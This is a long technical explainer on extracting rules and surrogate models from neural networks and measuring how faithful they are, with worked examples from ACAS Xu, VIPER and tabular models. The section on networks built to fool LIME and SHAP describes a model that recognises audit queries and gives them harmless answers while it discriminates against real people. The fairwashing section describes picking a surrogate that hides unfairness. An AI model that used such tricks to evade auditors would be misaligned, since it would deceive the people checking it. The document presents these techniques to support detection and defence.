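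This supports using such a model, but not reading rules from it. Given the two accuracies, the models must disagree on at least a quarter of the images. The largest weights can also be a poor guide, as Wong and colleagues' dense film-review classifier showed. A rule that lists only the named concepts leaves out whatever the other 500 units contribute.

### Turning concepts into formulas

Even a short weighted sum of concepts isn't yet an if-then rule. *Entropy-Based Logic Explanations of Neural Networks* (Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues) introduces a layer that selects a few concepts for each class and produces a logical formula. More layers can follow it, so the network isn't limited to weighted sums.

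Take an invented network that decides whether to brake from three concepts: pedestrian, cyclist and daylight. For each concept *j*, the layer adds up the absolute values of the weights leading out of it, giving γ<sub>j</sub>. It then makes the concepts compete for importance:

$$\alpha_j=\frac{e^{\gamma_j/\tau}}{\sum_l e^{\gamma_l/\tau}}$$

A lower τ concentrates importance on the concepts with the largest sums. If τ is 1 and the sums are 3, 2.8 and 0.5, the importances are 0.53, 0.43 and 0.04. The layer divides them by the largest, which gives 1, 0.82 and 0.08, and multiplies each concept's score by the result before using the score. Daylight now has very little influence because its score is multiplied by only 0.08.

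Training minimises the usual error plus a penalty on the *entropy* of the importances:

$$\text{error}+\lambda H(\alpha),\qquad H(\alpha)=-\sum_j\alpha_j\log\alpha_j$$

Entropy is zero when one concept has all the importance and highest when all are equally important. In the example it is 0.84, out of a maximum of 1.10. A larger λ pushes the network towards fewer concepts.

To extract a rule, the method drops every concept whose rescaled importance is below 0.5, which removes daylight. It rounds the remaining concept scores and the network's output to yes or no, then records the combinations that occur in the data:

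| Pedestrian | Cyclist | Network brakes? |
|---|---|---|
| yes | no | yes |
| no | yes | yes |
| yes | yes | yes |
| no | no | no |

Each row where the network brakes becomes a condition, such as "pedestrian and not cyclist". Joining the three conditions with "or" and simplifying gives the rule "brake if there is a pedestrian or a cyclist". In practice, the method adds the most common conditions first and stops when adding another doesn't improve the formula's accuracy on held-out data.

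This table contains only observed combinations. If no example had both a pedestrian and a cyclist, the third row would be missing, and the formula would become "brake if there is a pedestrian or a cyclist, but not both". The network might still brake for both, but anyone reading the formula would expect it not to. Rounding causes other mismatches. Concept scores of (0.1, 0.7) and (0.2, 0.9) both become (no, yes), even if the network treats them differently. The formula also leaves out daylight, which still has a small effect on the network.

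*Entropy-based Logic Explanations of Neural Networks* (2021) measures the resulting gap on unseen data. Fidelity here means how closely the formulas agree with the entropy network. Consistency means how often the same concepts appear in the formulas across five training runs.

| Task | Entropy network accuracy | Decision tree accuracy | Ordinary network accuracy | Formula fidelity | Consistency |
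|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survival in intensive care | 79.1% | 77.5% | 77.8% | 79.1% | 28.8% |
| Is a country an electoral democracy? | 94.5% | 85.6% | 94.5% | 90.9% | 46.3% |
| Odd or even digit | 99.8% | 99.8% | 99.7% | 99.6% | 100% |
| Bird species | 93.0% | 81.6% | 93.1% | 99.9% | 35.5% |

The entropy networks are about as accurate as ordinary networks and clearly more accurate than the trees on two tasks, although the researchers limited the trees' height to keep their rules short. For digits, the formulas exactly match the definition of odd and even numbers. But in intensive care, the task closest to a safety-critical use, the formulas disagree with the network for about one patient in five, and different training runs select mostly different concepts. The bird result may also be inflated, because each formula concerns only one of 200 species. If the score counts agreement one species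 at a time, a formula that is always false would score about 99.5%.

### Reading the formula from the weights

The networks in *Logic Explained Networks* (2021) also produce formulas through truth tables. Ragno, Plantevit and colleagues (2024), in *Transparent Explainable Logic Layers*, avoid the table by restricting the weights so that the rule follows from them directly. Their layer, TELL, has only positive weights, plus a constant that can be negative. AIhub's *TELL* (2025) gives this example:

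$$y=\sigma(5x_1+2x_2+2x_3-2.5)$$

The function σ turns the sum into a value between 0 and 1, which is above 0.5 when the sum is positive. If every input is 0 or 1, *x*₁ alone is enough, because 5 is more than 2.5. Neither *x*₂ nor *x*₃ is enough alone, but together they contribute 4. The exact rule is therefore "*x*₁, or both *x*₂ and *x*₃". Because the weights are positive, adding another active input cannot change a "yes" to a "no". The algorithm can sort the weights from largest to smallest and stop extending a combination as soon as it is sufficient.

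An exact rule can still be very long. If a layer has 20 equal weights and needs any 10 active inputs, a full list contains 184,756 minimal combinations, although "at least 10 of 20" describes them all. A layer with only positive weights also can't express "not" unless the engineer supplies the opposite concept, such as "no pedestrian", as another input.

The rule is exact only for yes/no inputs. Suppose *x*₁ is 0 and a soft bottleneck gives both *x*₂ and *x*₃ a score of 0.6. Both scores round to yes, which satisfies the rule, but the layer's sum is 1.2 + 1.2 − 2.5 = −0.1, so it outputs "no". *Logic of Hypotheses* (2025) avoids such mismatches by using Gödel fuzzy logic, where "and" takes the smaller of two values and "or" takes the larger. Applying "and" to two scores of 0.6 then gives 0.6, which still rounds to yes. Multiplying them, as some other logic layers do, would give 0.36, which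 rounds to no.

### Naming features after training

Concepts need labels, but for tables such as bank or hospital records, people may not know in advance which combinations matter. In *XNNTAB*, Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025) train the network to learn its own features and then describe each one with a rule. Their model, XNNTab, adds a *sparse autoencoder* to an ordinary network. This is a small network that rewrites a layer's values as a combination of features, only some of which are active at a time.

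If *h* holds the values in the last hidden layer, the autoencoder computes features *f* and uses them to reconstruct *h*:

$$f=\text{ReLU}(Mh+b),\qquad \hat h=M^{T}f$$

Elhadri and colleagues then retrain the decision layer *W* to take the reconstruction *ĥ* as input. The layer's scores are *W*ĥ = (*WM*<sup>T</sup>)*f*, so each feature has a single weight for each output.

To name a feature, they collect the training records that activate it most strongly and search for a short rule that covers as many of them as possible. The rule must not cover any other training records. The best-known of their datasets, Adult, contains 48,842 people, and the task is to predict whether each earns more than $50,000 a year. For feature 40, the published rule is:

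- the person is not married
- their education level is below 13 (less than a bachelor's degree)
- their capital gain is at most 8,028.

This rule covers 11,625 of the 15,294 records that strongly activate the feature, or 76%. The other 3,669 are for people who are married, have more education or have larger capital gains. The rule and strong activation agree on about 88% of the roughly 31,700 training records. The rule was derived from these same records, so agreement on new records could be lower.

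The label is therefore a surrogate for the feature, with its own fidelity gap. Other labels are much less faithful. The rule for feature 63 describes women aged 18 or under who work at most 24 hours a week, but it covers only 24% of the records that strongly activate the feature. Someone checking the model for discrimination might conclude that this feature is about young women, when about three quarters of its strong activations come from people the rule doesn't describe. The rules also describe only strong activations, while the decision layer uses each feature's exact value, even when it is weak.

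An average decision on this dataset involves 28.7 active features. If each of 29 labels were right for 99% of people, up to 29% of people could still have at least one wrong label. On a dataset of forest types, the average is 115 active features. Some features have no rule but still affect the output. Others have nearly identical rules. Features 9, 8 and 54 all describe unmarried people with limited education, with age limits of 37, 34 and 31. *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks for Tabular Data* (2025), an earlier account of the method, describes a plan to remove redundant rules.

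XNNTab predicts about as well as the ordinary network on both Adult and a gesture-recognition task. On Adult, its macro F1, a score that weights each class equally, is 0.795, compared with 0.796 for the ordinary network and 0.787 for a decision tree. On the gesture task, the scores are 0.634, 0.632 and 0.448, in the same order. These scores don't measure agreement with the original network.

### A tree on top of image features

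A decision tree can also replace the last part of an image network. Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán, in *Neurosymbolic models based on hybrids of convolutional neural networks and decision trees*, kept the convolutional layers of LeNet-5, a small image network, and trained a tree to imitate the layers after them. They trained the tree on 400 features from the last convolutional layer, with the network's own outputs as labels. The images showed ten kinds of clothing and accessories.

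Each question in this *sparse oblique tree* tests a weighted sum of features, like the slanted braking rule. A penalty sets most of the weights to zero. The training algorithm starts with a complete tree and repeatedly improves the questions at one depth while keeping the rest fixed. The best tree had 12 leaves and 1,298 non-zero weights, compared with 59,134 weights in the layers it replaced. It misclassified 11.7% of test images, about one percentage point more than the network. The best CART tree, which tested one feature at a time, had 5,567 nodes and misclassified 23.4%. By the limits in the previous section, the oblique tree and the network could disagree on between about 1% and 22% of images.

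The tree has only twelve leaves, but it is still hard to read because each question uses almost 120 weights on average. The question that separates trainers from bags uses 32 features. Nobody can put their weighted sum into words exactly, but the researchers could calculate which part of the image each feature covers. The most important ones cover the upper left, where a bag usually has a corner and a shoe has a gap. The researchers took a bag that both the tree and the original network had classified as a shoe and drew in the missing corner. Both models then classified it correctly. This supports the explanation "a corner here suggests a bag" for both models, though only for one image.

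### When one feature means several things

Knowing which part of an input activates a feature doesn't establish what the feature responds to there. It may respond to several unrelated things, in which case researchers call it *polysemantic*. One proposed explanation is that networks represent more concepts than they have units, so some units must help represent several concepts.

Suppose a feature in a braking network responds to both pedestrians and upright signposts. An engineer looks at the ten images that activate it most strongly, sees a pedestrian in each and writes "if there is a pedestrian, brake". The sparse layer's rule, "if this feature is active, brake", is still exact, but the version in words is wrong because the vehicle also brakes for signposts. If the engineer then reduces the feature's weight to stop the unnecessary braking, the vehicle may stop braking for pedestrians.

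Sparse autoencoders can separate such mixtures into features with a single meaning, but the features still need names. De Santis and colleagues automate the naming for image networks. They show the language model GPT-4.1 ten images that activate a feature and ten that don't, and ask it for a name. They treat this name as "only a hypothesis" and have GPT-4.1 label up to 1,000 images per concept according to whether the named thing is present. The final model uses a new concept layer trained on these labels instead of the autoencoder's features, and a sparse layer then makes the decision.

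This gives the name a testable meaning, since anyone can check the concept's predictions against labelled images. But the new concept no longer has to match the feature it was based on. If the original feature responded to pedestrians and signposts and the new concept responds only to pedestrians, the rule in words may describe the new model well but miss the original network's response to signposts. The sparse layer also uses the concepts' continuous scores, so leakage remains possible. De Santis and colleagues limit it by restricting how many concepts contribute to each decision.

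## How is the fidelity gap measured, and where do the disagreements lie?

A fidelity score does not show whether a surrogate's disagreements with the original network are harmless or concentrated in the few situations that matter most.

### Rare events

Suppose that 95% of the states a collision-avoidance network meets call for no action, and that a surrogate agrees with the network on all of them. In the other 5% the network advises a turn, and the surrogate agrees only 60% of the time. Its fidelity is

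$$0.95\times 1+0.05\times 0.60=0.98$$

A fidelity of 98% sounds excellent, but anyone who used the surrogate to predict the network's turns would be wrong two times in five.

Boniol and colleagues found a gap of this kind in ACAS Xu, although there the network itself approximates a lookup table. They compared the outputs of five of the 45 networks, one for each previous advisory, with the certified tables.

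| Network | Match where the table gives "clear of conflict" | Match where the table advises a turn |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.76% | 57.44% |
| 2 | 96.58% | 69.95% |
| 3 | 92.30% | 68.53% |
| 4 | 98.54% | 59.58% |
| 5 | 98.22% | 59.87% |

If 95% of states were clear of conflict, the first network would still match its table 95.7% of the time overall. Boniol and colleagues attribute the pattern to the shape of the regions, because "clear of conflict" fills large, uniform areas that are easy to learn, while the turn advisories fall in narrow areas with complicated boundaries. Some of the mismatch may also come from differences between tables, since Julian and colleagues worked with 120 million grid points and the five certified tables hold about 450 million.

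Boniol and colleagues propose replacing the networks with binary decision diagrams, which shrink each 944 MB table to between 1.8 and 2.8 MB. The networks for one table need only 0.5 MB, but this rises to at least 65 MB if engineers add a "safety net" of table fragments for the regions where the networks are unreliable. The researchers confirmed that the program generated from the diagrams matches every table entry, so its fidelity gap on the grid is zero. They also used the diagrams to show that some properties proved for a few of the networks are false for the tables. However, the program is about 1.5 million lines long, so nobody could read it as a set of rules. It also leaves out the scores behind each advisory, which ACAS Xu needs when there is more than one intruder.

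### Correcting for chance

*Cohen's kappa* adjusts agreement for the amount that two models would reach by chance:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here *p*<sub>o</sub> is the observed agreement, and *p*<sub>e</sub> is the agreement we would expect if each model kept its own mix of outputs but assigned them to states at random. If we treat all turns as one output, the network in the first example turns in 5% of states and the surrogate in 3%. Chance agreement is 0.95 × 0.97 + 0.05 × 0.03 = 0.923, which gives a kappa of 0.74. A surrogate that always outputs "clear of conflict" has a fidelity of 95% but a kappa of zero. *Towards consistency of rule-based explainer and black box model* (2024) uses kappa in this way to compare opaque models with rule-based surrogates.

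Kappa in this basic form still counts all disagreements equally. A surrogate that outputs "strong right" when the network outputs "strong left" is penalized no more than one that outputs "weak left". Swapping the two models also leaves kappa unchanged, so it can't distinguish a surrogate that misses turns from one that adds them.

### Numerical outputs

When the output is a number, such as a risk score, the usual measure is R²:

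$$R^2=1-\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(N(x)-S(x))^2\big]}{\operatorname{Var}(N(x))}$$

R² is also based on an average, so it can hide a large error in a small group. If a surrogate matches a clinical model's scores exactly for 90% of patients but is off by 1 for the rest, the mean squared difference is 0.1. If the model's scores have a variance of 2, R² is still 0.95.

Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, tested whether an auditor would notice errors of this size. They trained eight models to predict outcomes after a stroke and made 24 copies, each with one planted flaw. In some copies, they lowered the score for one group of patients by 1 on the log-odds scale, which divides the odds of a bad outcome by about 2.7. OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Astra then audited all 32 models three times each, using only their predictions.

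Its surrogates had a mean R² of 0.976 across all the models. They were least faithful for neural networks, with a mean R² of 0.941 and an average difference of 0.269 in log-odds, enough to move a predicted risk from 50% to 57%. They were also long, with a median of 128 terms.

GPT-6 Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs, but it also reported many other problems. Of the 1,089 reports that a program could check, 60% failed. Most of the failed reports described real but small effects, but 15% of all checkable reports described effects that the researchers couldn't find in the model. A script written to look for the three kinds of planted flaw found all 24. GPT-6 Astra also had a hint, because its instructions named the same three kinds.

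A high R² against the network doesn't make a surrogate a good predictor either. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, trained a small network to predict medical insurance costs and fitted a linear surrogate to its outputs, with a fidelity R² of 0.92. Against the true costs, the network's R² was 0.87 and the surrogate's was 0.67, lower than the 0.78 of a linear model fitted directly to the data.

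This result comes from one network on one dataset and may be unusual. On the data used for fitting, a least-squares surrogate can do worse than the plain linear model only if the network's errors follow a linear trend in the inputs, which better training might remove. Still, the result shows that a faithful surrogate isn't necessarily the best source for someone who wants to learn about insurance costs rather than about the network.

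### Fidelity by region

Eshbaugh also tested fidelity outside the training range. A network learned to predict Californian house prices from districts in the middle 80% by income, and a linear surrogate learned to imitate the network. Fidelity was about 0.65 in those districts and about the same in the richest 10%, but only 0.289 in the poorest 10%. In the richest districts, the surrogate predicted prices better than the network did, even though its fidelity had hardly changed.

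Overall disagreement is a weighted average of the disagreement in each region:

$$D=\sum_k \mu(A_k)\,D_k$$

Here μ(*A*<sub>k</sub>) is the share of test inputs in region *A*<sub>k</sub>, and *D*<sub>k</sub> is the disagreement there. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, uses this formula to show a weakness in how researchers score local surrogates. He fitted a simple surrogate around each of 50 points near the decision boundary of a small network with two inputs, then measured the squared difference between the surrogate's and the network's probabilities on new samples.

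| Distance from the explained point | Share of samples | Mean squared difference |
|---|---|---|
| Under 0.3 | 4.3% | 0.109 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 17.4% | 0.084 |
| 0.7 or more | 78.3% | 0.044 |
| All | 100% | 0.054 |

The surrogates were meant to explain the network's behaviour at the chosen points, but disagreement near those points was twice the overall figure. At the points, where the network's probability was about 0.5, the surrogate was off by 0.19 on average. Burger chose points near the boundary, where a simple surrogate is likely to struggle, so the difference may be smaller elsewhere. However, borderline decisions are often the ones an investigator most wants to explain.

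Burger also compares each surrogate with a trivial model that always outputs the network's average probability. The surrogates disagreed with the network 74% less than the trivial model did over the whole neighbourhood, but only 26% less close to the point being explained.

### Agreement under intervention

A surrogate can match the network on every recorded input for the wrong reason. Suppose fast intruders always fly high in the recorded encounters. A surrogate might use altitude where the network uses speed, and the two would agree every time. An engineer can tell the surrogate from the network with an *intervention*, changing the altitude while keeping the speed fixed.

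Biloš, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models*, include intervention in an unusually demanding test. They study networks that take a table in which only some rows have labels, and predict the missing labels without further training. For each network they propose a simple rule that might reproduce its outputs. They call a rule a faithful surrogate if it meets four criteria:

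- its probabilities have a correlation of at least 0.85 with the network's
- its accuracy is within 3 percentage points of the network's
- its kappa with the network is at least 0.8 on held-out data
- it survives an intervention that preserves only the parts of the network named in the rule.

The surrogate in the first example, with its fidelity of 98%, would fail the third criterion.

The proposed rule for the network TabPFNv2 is a weighted vote, in which layer 9 gives each labelled row a weight and the rule picks the label with the highest total. For TabICLv2, the rule averages the network's internal representations of each class and chooses the class with the nearest average. The first rule met the criteria on 40 of 49 datasets and the second on 43. A weighted vote also had a correlation of 0.89 with a third network, Mitra, but it did not meet the criteria because it was 4.5 points less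 accurate than Mitra.

One intervention gave every row the same weight in layer 9 of TabPFNv2. Accuracy fell from 87% to 49%, no better than always choosing the most common label, so the network depends on these weights. It may also depend on other things, and Biloš and colleagues note that later layers may contribute when there are many classes. The rule's correlation with the network fell from 0.93 for two classes to 0.80 for ten.

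The number of datasets passed also doesn't show how badly a rule does on the others. Averaged over all 49 datasets, the vote was 5.0 points less accurate than TabPFNv2. If it was within 3 points on 40 of them, it must have been at least about 14 points less accurate, on average, on the other nine.

### How many tests are enough?

All of these measures are estimates from a sample. If the true rate of disagreement is *p*, the probability of seeing no disagreement in *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)<sup>n</sup>. Setting this to 0.05 gives the largest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence:

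$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

| Tests without a disagreement | Upper bound on the rate |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 |
| 1.5 million | 2 in a million |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion |

A single disagreement raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*.

The bound is much weaker for rare outputs. If the network advises a turn in 5% of states, 1,000 random tests include only about 50 turns. Perfect agreement on those 50 still allows a disagreement rate of about 6% among turns. If an advisory occurs in one state out of 10,000, there is a 90% chance that the sample contains no examples of it.

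With a small network, an engineer can run more tests, because the network's outputs are the reference answers. On Boniol and colleagues' desktop computer, an ACAS Xu network took an average of 1.6 microseconds per state, so 3 billion queries would take about 80 minutes. The engineer can also deliberately sample rare states and report fidelity on them separately.

Sampling from the distribution that the system will encounter in service is harder. Successive states in a flight are nearly identical, so 1,000 of them provide much less evidence than 1,000 independent tests. The bound also no longer applies if traffic patterns change.

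### Searching for disagreements

Engineers can look for conditions that the disagreements share. Deé-Lukács, Földvári and Pataricza, in *Evaluation of Embedded AI Through Model Difference Analysis*, compared a decision tree with a neural network that detects faults in a metro train's air supply. The tree isn't strictly a surrogate, because they fitted it to the true fault labels and trained it to miss as few faults as possible.

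| Network | Tree | Truth | Records |
|---|---|---|---|
| no fault | no fault | no fault | 292,282 |
| fault | fault | fault | 5,955 |
| no fault | fault | no fault | 3,736 |
| fault | fault | no fault | 1,279 |
| no fault | fault | fault | 90 |
| fault | no fault | no fault | 47 |
| fault | no fault | fault | 1 |

These counts imply 98.7% agreement and a kappa of 0.78, but the network reports no fault in 35% of the records where the tree reports one. The most urgent cases are the 90 real faults that the network missed and the tree caught.

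Deé-Lukács and colleagues fitted rules to the records where only the network was wrong. One rule covers records with a discharge-valve pressure between −0.01 and 1.684, an oil temperature between 66.6 and 70.225, and a pneumatic-panel pressure below 6.86. Engineers could test the network further or collect more training data under these conditions. But they would need the true labels to find the 1,279 false alarms that the two models share, because comparing the models only shows where they disagree.

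DeltaXplainer, a method from *Dynamic Interpretability for Model Comparison via Decision Rules* (2023), automates this kind of search for any two models. It labels each sample "agree" or "disagree", fits a decision tree to those labels, and keeps the paths that lead to "disagree".

Haldar, Saha and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable Differencing of Machine Learning Models*, argue that such rules don't show where in each model's decision process the difference arises. They instead fit a tree to each model and make the two trees share their first questions, separating them only when at least one model's outputs become easy to split. In one example, two breast-cancer classifiers follow the same path until one measurement reaches 116.05, then differ if that measurement is below 118.85 and another is below 0.1. Because this rule compares the trees rather than the classifiers, a refinement step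 further splits the leaves involved if they don't match their classifier well.

These methods can't find a disagreement in a region without samples. Wei, Nair and colleagues (2022), in *On the Safety of Interpretable Machine Learning*, search for the worst case instead:

$$\max_{x\in C} D\big(f(x),f_0(x)\big)$$

Here *f* is the model being examined, *f*₀ is a trusted reference model and *D* measures the difference between their outputs. The set *C* contains every input the model could receive, however unlikely. If both models are decision trees, each leaf has a constant output, so the search only has to compare leaves that overlap. A tree with 20 leaves and one with 30 need at most 600 comparisons.

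Wei and colleagues illustrate this with mortgage data, using a decision tree as the trusted model. A new model gave some applicants whose debt payments exceeded 52% of their income much higher approval probabilities than the tree did. All of them had requested preapproval, which the new model weighted heavily. An expert might decide that the tree's rejections were correct. In another group, the new model's varied predictions looked more sensible than the tree's single figure. A large deviation is therefore a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that the new model is at fault.

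The search is exact for trees and for models that add up a separate contribution from each input. Wei and colleagues leave specialised methods for neural networks to future work. Another option is to use a solver to look for any input on which two models differ. *On Neural Network Equivalence Checking using SMT Solvers* (Eleftheriadis, Kekatos and colleagues, 2022) does this for pairs of networks, but reports significant limits on network size. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) applies the same idea to circuits taken from transformers, the type of network behind most language models. The solver either proves that a circuit matches a simple program throughout a stated domain or returns a counterexample. The problem can be hard even without neural networks. Vidal and Ferry cite a 2020 proof by Vidal and Schiffer that deciding whether one decision tree is equivalent to a tree ensemble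 is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case.

### Networks built to fool LIME and SHAP

A developer can also create disagreements on purpose. LIME and SHAP, another popular method that scores the contribution of each input, both query a model with altered copies of real inputs. These copies often look unlike real data. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes how Slack and colleagues exploited this in 2020. Their deceptive model *E* contains a biased model *B*, a harmless model *H* and a detector that tries to recognise altered inputs:

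$$E(x)=\begin{cases}B(x)&\text{if } x \text{ looks like real data}\\ H(x)&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The deployed model discriminated in its decisions about real people, but most queries from LIME or SHAP went to the harmless model, so the resulting explanations consistently looked fair.

Burger's experiments, which weren't about deception, suggest how easy detection can be. He used LIME on census records with whole-number ages and working hours. In 99.9% of the altered records, at least one of these numbers was no longer whole, so a detector could recognise nearly all of them by checking for decimals.

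An obvious defence is to query the model with realistic inputs. When Burger drew complete records from similar real people, an anomaly detector flagged 4.2% of them, compared with 35.9% of LIME's altered records. A detector like Slack and colleagues' would therefore have far fewer unusual records to detect. But querying with real records doesn't test how the model behaves in situations nobody has recorded, which is often what a safety engineer wants to know.

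Other defences try to detect the deception. An auditor can compare the model's outputs for altered inputs with its outputs for similar real inputs, then discard the queries where the two are inconsistent. *SHLIME* (2025) proposes a defence for both LIME and SHAP. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) recreates the attack to test whether measures of explanation quality can detect it. This is a difficult test because the honest and deceptive models make nearly the same predictions on real data.

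### Surrogates chosen to make a model look fair

An owner can also leave the network unchanged and pick a surrogate that makes it look better than it is. *Fairwashing* (2019) demonstrates this with LaundryML, an algorithm that generates many rule lists that imitate an unfair model, with requirements for both fidelity and fairness. The owner can then publish one that matches most of the model's decisions but appears to treat groups equally.

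A surrogate can hide a network's unequal approval rates and still have high fidelity. In a hypothetical example, a lender's network approves 70% of applicants from group A and 50% from group B, which makes up a tenth of all applicants. The surrogate matches every decision for group A. In group B, it approves everyone the network approves plus another 20% of the group, so its approval rate is 70% for both groups. It disagrees with the network on only 2% of all applicants, so its fidelity is 98%.

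One defence against fairwashing is to compare fidelity between groups. In this example it is 100% for group A and 80% for group B, which should raise suspicion. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) notes that some difference between groups is inevitable when a surrogate is imperfect, and that fairwashing can't in general be eliminated.

A careful deceiver could also avoid the difference. Suppose the surrogate rejects 10% of group A whom the network approves, and approves 10% of group B whom the network rejects. Both groups now have an approval rate of 60% and a fidelity of 90%. An auditor would have to look at the direction of the disagreements to notice that they all favour group B.

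The same thing can happen without any intent to deceive. An engineer who fits 20 trees to a flight-control network and submits the one with the most sensible rules may have picked the tree that leaves out the network's strangest behaviour. Reviewers can reduce this risk by fitting their own surrogates and by measuring important properties on the network itself. In the lending example, they could find the 20-point difference without a surrogate by running the network on real applications and counting approvals in each group.

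## Does a safety proof about the surrogate hold for the network?

Suppose a solver proves that a surrogate tree never advises a left turn when an intruder is close on the left. The original network also has this property on every input where its output matches the tree's. The proof doesn't apply to the network on the other inputs, which make up one in fifty at 98% fidelity.

The problem is worse for a policy, because each action affects which states come next. If the network turns when the tree would have carried on, the drone may enter states the tree would never have reached. A safety property for a policy usually covers a whole run, for example "the drone doesn't collide within 200 steps", so a single early disagreement can make the proof irrelevant to the rest of the run.

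### How small errors compound

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) analyses a learner that imitates an expert. In rule extraction, the learner is the surrogate *S* and the expert is the original network *N*. Let ε be the share of states visited by *N* on which *S* disagrees with it, and let *T* be the number of steps in a run. Each step has a penalty between 0 and 1.

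If every disagreement affected only one step, they would add at most ε*T* to the cost of an average run. But after one mistake the learner may be in a state unlike any in its training data, and it may then get every later step wrong. A mistake can therefore spoil up to *T* steps, which gives

$$J(S)\le J(N)+T^2\varepsilon$$

where *J* is the expected total cost of a run. If ε is 0.1% and a run has 200 steps, ε*T* is only 0.2, but *T*²ε is 40. Ross and colleagues cite problems in which the extra cost really does grow with the square of *T*.

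Their remedy is DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), which trains the learner on the states that it gets itself into. The expert controls the first runs, and the algorithm fits the learner to its actions. The learner then takes control while the algorithm records the states it visits and what the expert would have done in each. The algorithm adds these examples to the earlier ones, refits the learner and repeats the process. If ε is the disagreement on the learner's own states, the bound becomes

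$$J(S)\le J(N)+uT\varepsilon$$

Here *u* is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. When the expert can recover within a few steps, *u* is small and the extra cost grows only in proportion to *T*. When one wrong action is fatal, *u* can be as large as *T*, and the bound is no better than before. *Safety Meets Speed* (2025) uses the same kind of training and gets a similar bound for a neural network that imitates a slower controller.

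### VIPER

Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, adapted DAgger to extract decision trees that a solver can check. Their algorithm, VIPER, repeats four steps:

1. Run the current tree (or the network, in the first round) and record the states it visits.
2. Label each state with the network's action and add it to the data.
3. Draw a training set from the data, favouring states where a wrong action would be costly.
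4. Fit a CART tree to this training set.

After the last round, VIPER keeps the tree that did best in validation.

To decide which states to favour, VIPER uses estimates of future reward. *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the expected total reward for taking action *a* in state *s* and following the network from then on. *V*(*s*) is the expected reward if the network chooses this action too. The weight of a state is

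$$w(s)=V(s)-\min_a Q(s,a)$$

which is the most that one wrong action there can cost. Suppose *V* is 100 in open sky and the worst action still leads to a reward of 99. The weight is 1. Just before a possible collision, *V* might also be 100, but the worst action leads to 0, so the weight is 100. VIPER draws the second state 100 times as often, and CART devotes more of its questions to getting it right.

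#### Higher agreement, worse policy

Bastani and colleagues prove that ranking policies by agreement can put them in the wrong order. In a small version of their example, a robot starts at 0 in a corridor with positions numbered from −9 to 9. It gets a reward of 30 for taking a trapdoor at −8, 29.5 for reaching the right-hand end, and nothing for reaching the left-hand end. The network steers the robot left and into the trapdoor.

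The policy "always go left" agrees with the network at nine of the ten positions it visits, but it goes past the trapdoor and earns nothing. "Always go right" agrees with the network at only one of its ten positions but earns 29.5, and VIPER's weighted measure correctly ranks it higher. It could replace the network with almost no loss of reward, but it is useless as an explanation of how the network behaves.

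Liu, Chen and Tan (2023), in *Fidelity-Induced Interpretable Policy Extraction for Reinforcement Learning*, argue that VIPER prioritizes reward over fidelity. In a small battle in the video game StarCraft II, VIPER's trees won 77.8% of games but chose the network's action only 66.0% of the time. When Liu and colleagues added a penalty for disagreement, agreement rose to 89.3% and the win rate to 87.7%.

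A surrogate can outperform its network. In *MoËT*, Vasic, Petrovic and colleagues (2019) extracted policies for a spacecraft-landing game. The original network scored 190.9 on average, the best VIPER tree about 215, and the best of their own surrogates, which combine several small trees, more than 260. A surrogate that scores so much higher must act differently from the network, so a proof about the surrogate may not apply to the network.

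#### Smaller trees and faster checks

For the Atari game Pong, VIPER needed a tree with 769 nodes to get a perfect score, while DAgger needed one with 7,967. Bastani and colleagues then took five game states and calculated how much each could change before the tree chose a different action. This took less than 3 seconds per state for the VIPER tree and 36 to 40 seconds for the DAgger tree. With Reluplex, the same calculation for a neural network took 12 to 649 seconds for four of the states, and the solver hadn't finished the fifth after an hour.

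The network in this comparison wasn't the one that VIPER had imitated. VIPER's tree uses seven numbers, such as the position and speed of the ball, but the network it imitates plays from images of the screen. A result about small changes to the seven numbers therefore can't transfer directly to that network.

### A counterexample in Pong

Bastani and colleagues had no equations for how Atari Pong behaves, so they couldn't prove that a tree would never lose. They wrote a simpler version, in which a ball bounces off three walls and a paddle at the bottom. They trained a network to play it and extracted a 31-node tree from the network. In tests, the network and the tree both kept the ball in play for the maximum of 250 steps.

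The researchers divided the game into rallies so that the proof would cover a game of any length. The screen is 20 units high and the ball moves vertically by at least 1 unit per step, so it can go down and return to the upper half within 40 steps. If every start in the upper half leads back there without a miss, the same argument applies to the next rally, and the tree never loses. The tree and the ball's motion both follow linear formulas within separate regions, so the researchers could write the condition on starts in the upper half as linear inequalities for the Z3 solver.

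Z3 found a counterexample. When the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle moves back and forth and may miss it. The researchers could fix this by adding a question at the top of the tree that selects a safer action in that region, or by making the paddle one unit longer. With either repair, Z3 proved that the tree never loses. Each check took just under 5 seconds.

The original network didn't have the fault that made the proof fail for the original tree. Bastani and colleagues add that they have "no way of knowing" whether the network has other faults. The successful proof for the repaired tree doesn't rule out faults that only the network has.

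### A proof for five drones

*Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (Farooq and Iqbal, 2026) tests how closely a decision tree's safety results match those of the original networks. Simulated drones move on a 20-by-20 grid, send each other messages and try to reach three targets within 200 steps.

Farooq and Iqbal fitted a CART tree to each drone's network, using 100,000 recorded decisions. With only the 14 raw inputs, the trees matched the networks 78.2% of the time. Adding hand-designed features, such as the distance to the nearest target and the number of drones within communication range, raised this to 97.9%. Each tree had about 1,800 internal nodes, too many to read. They suggest that auditors extract only the parts that lead to likely collisions, which have 8 to 15 nodes.

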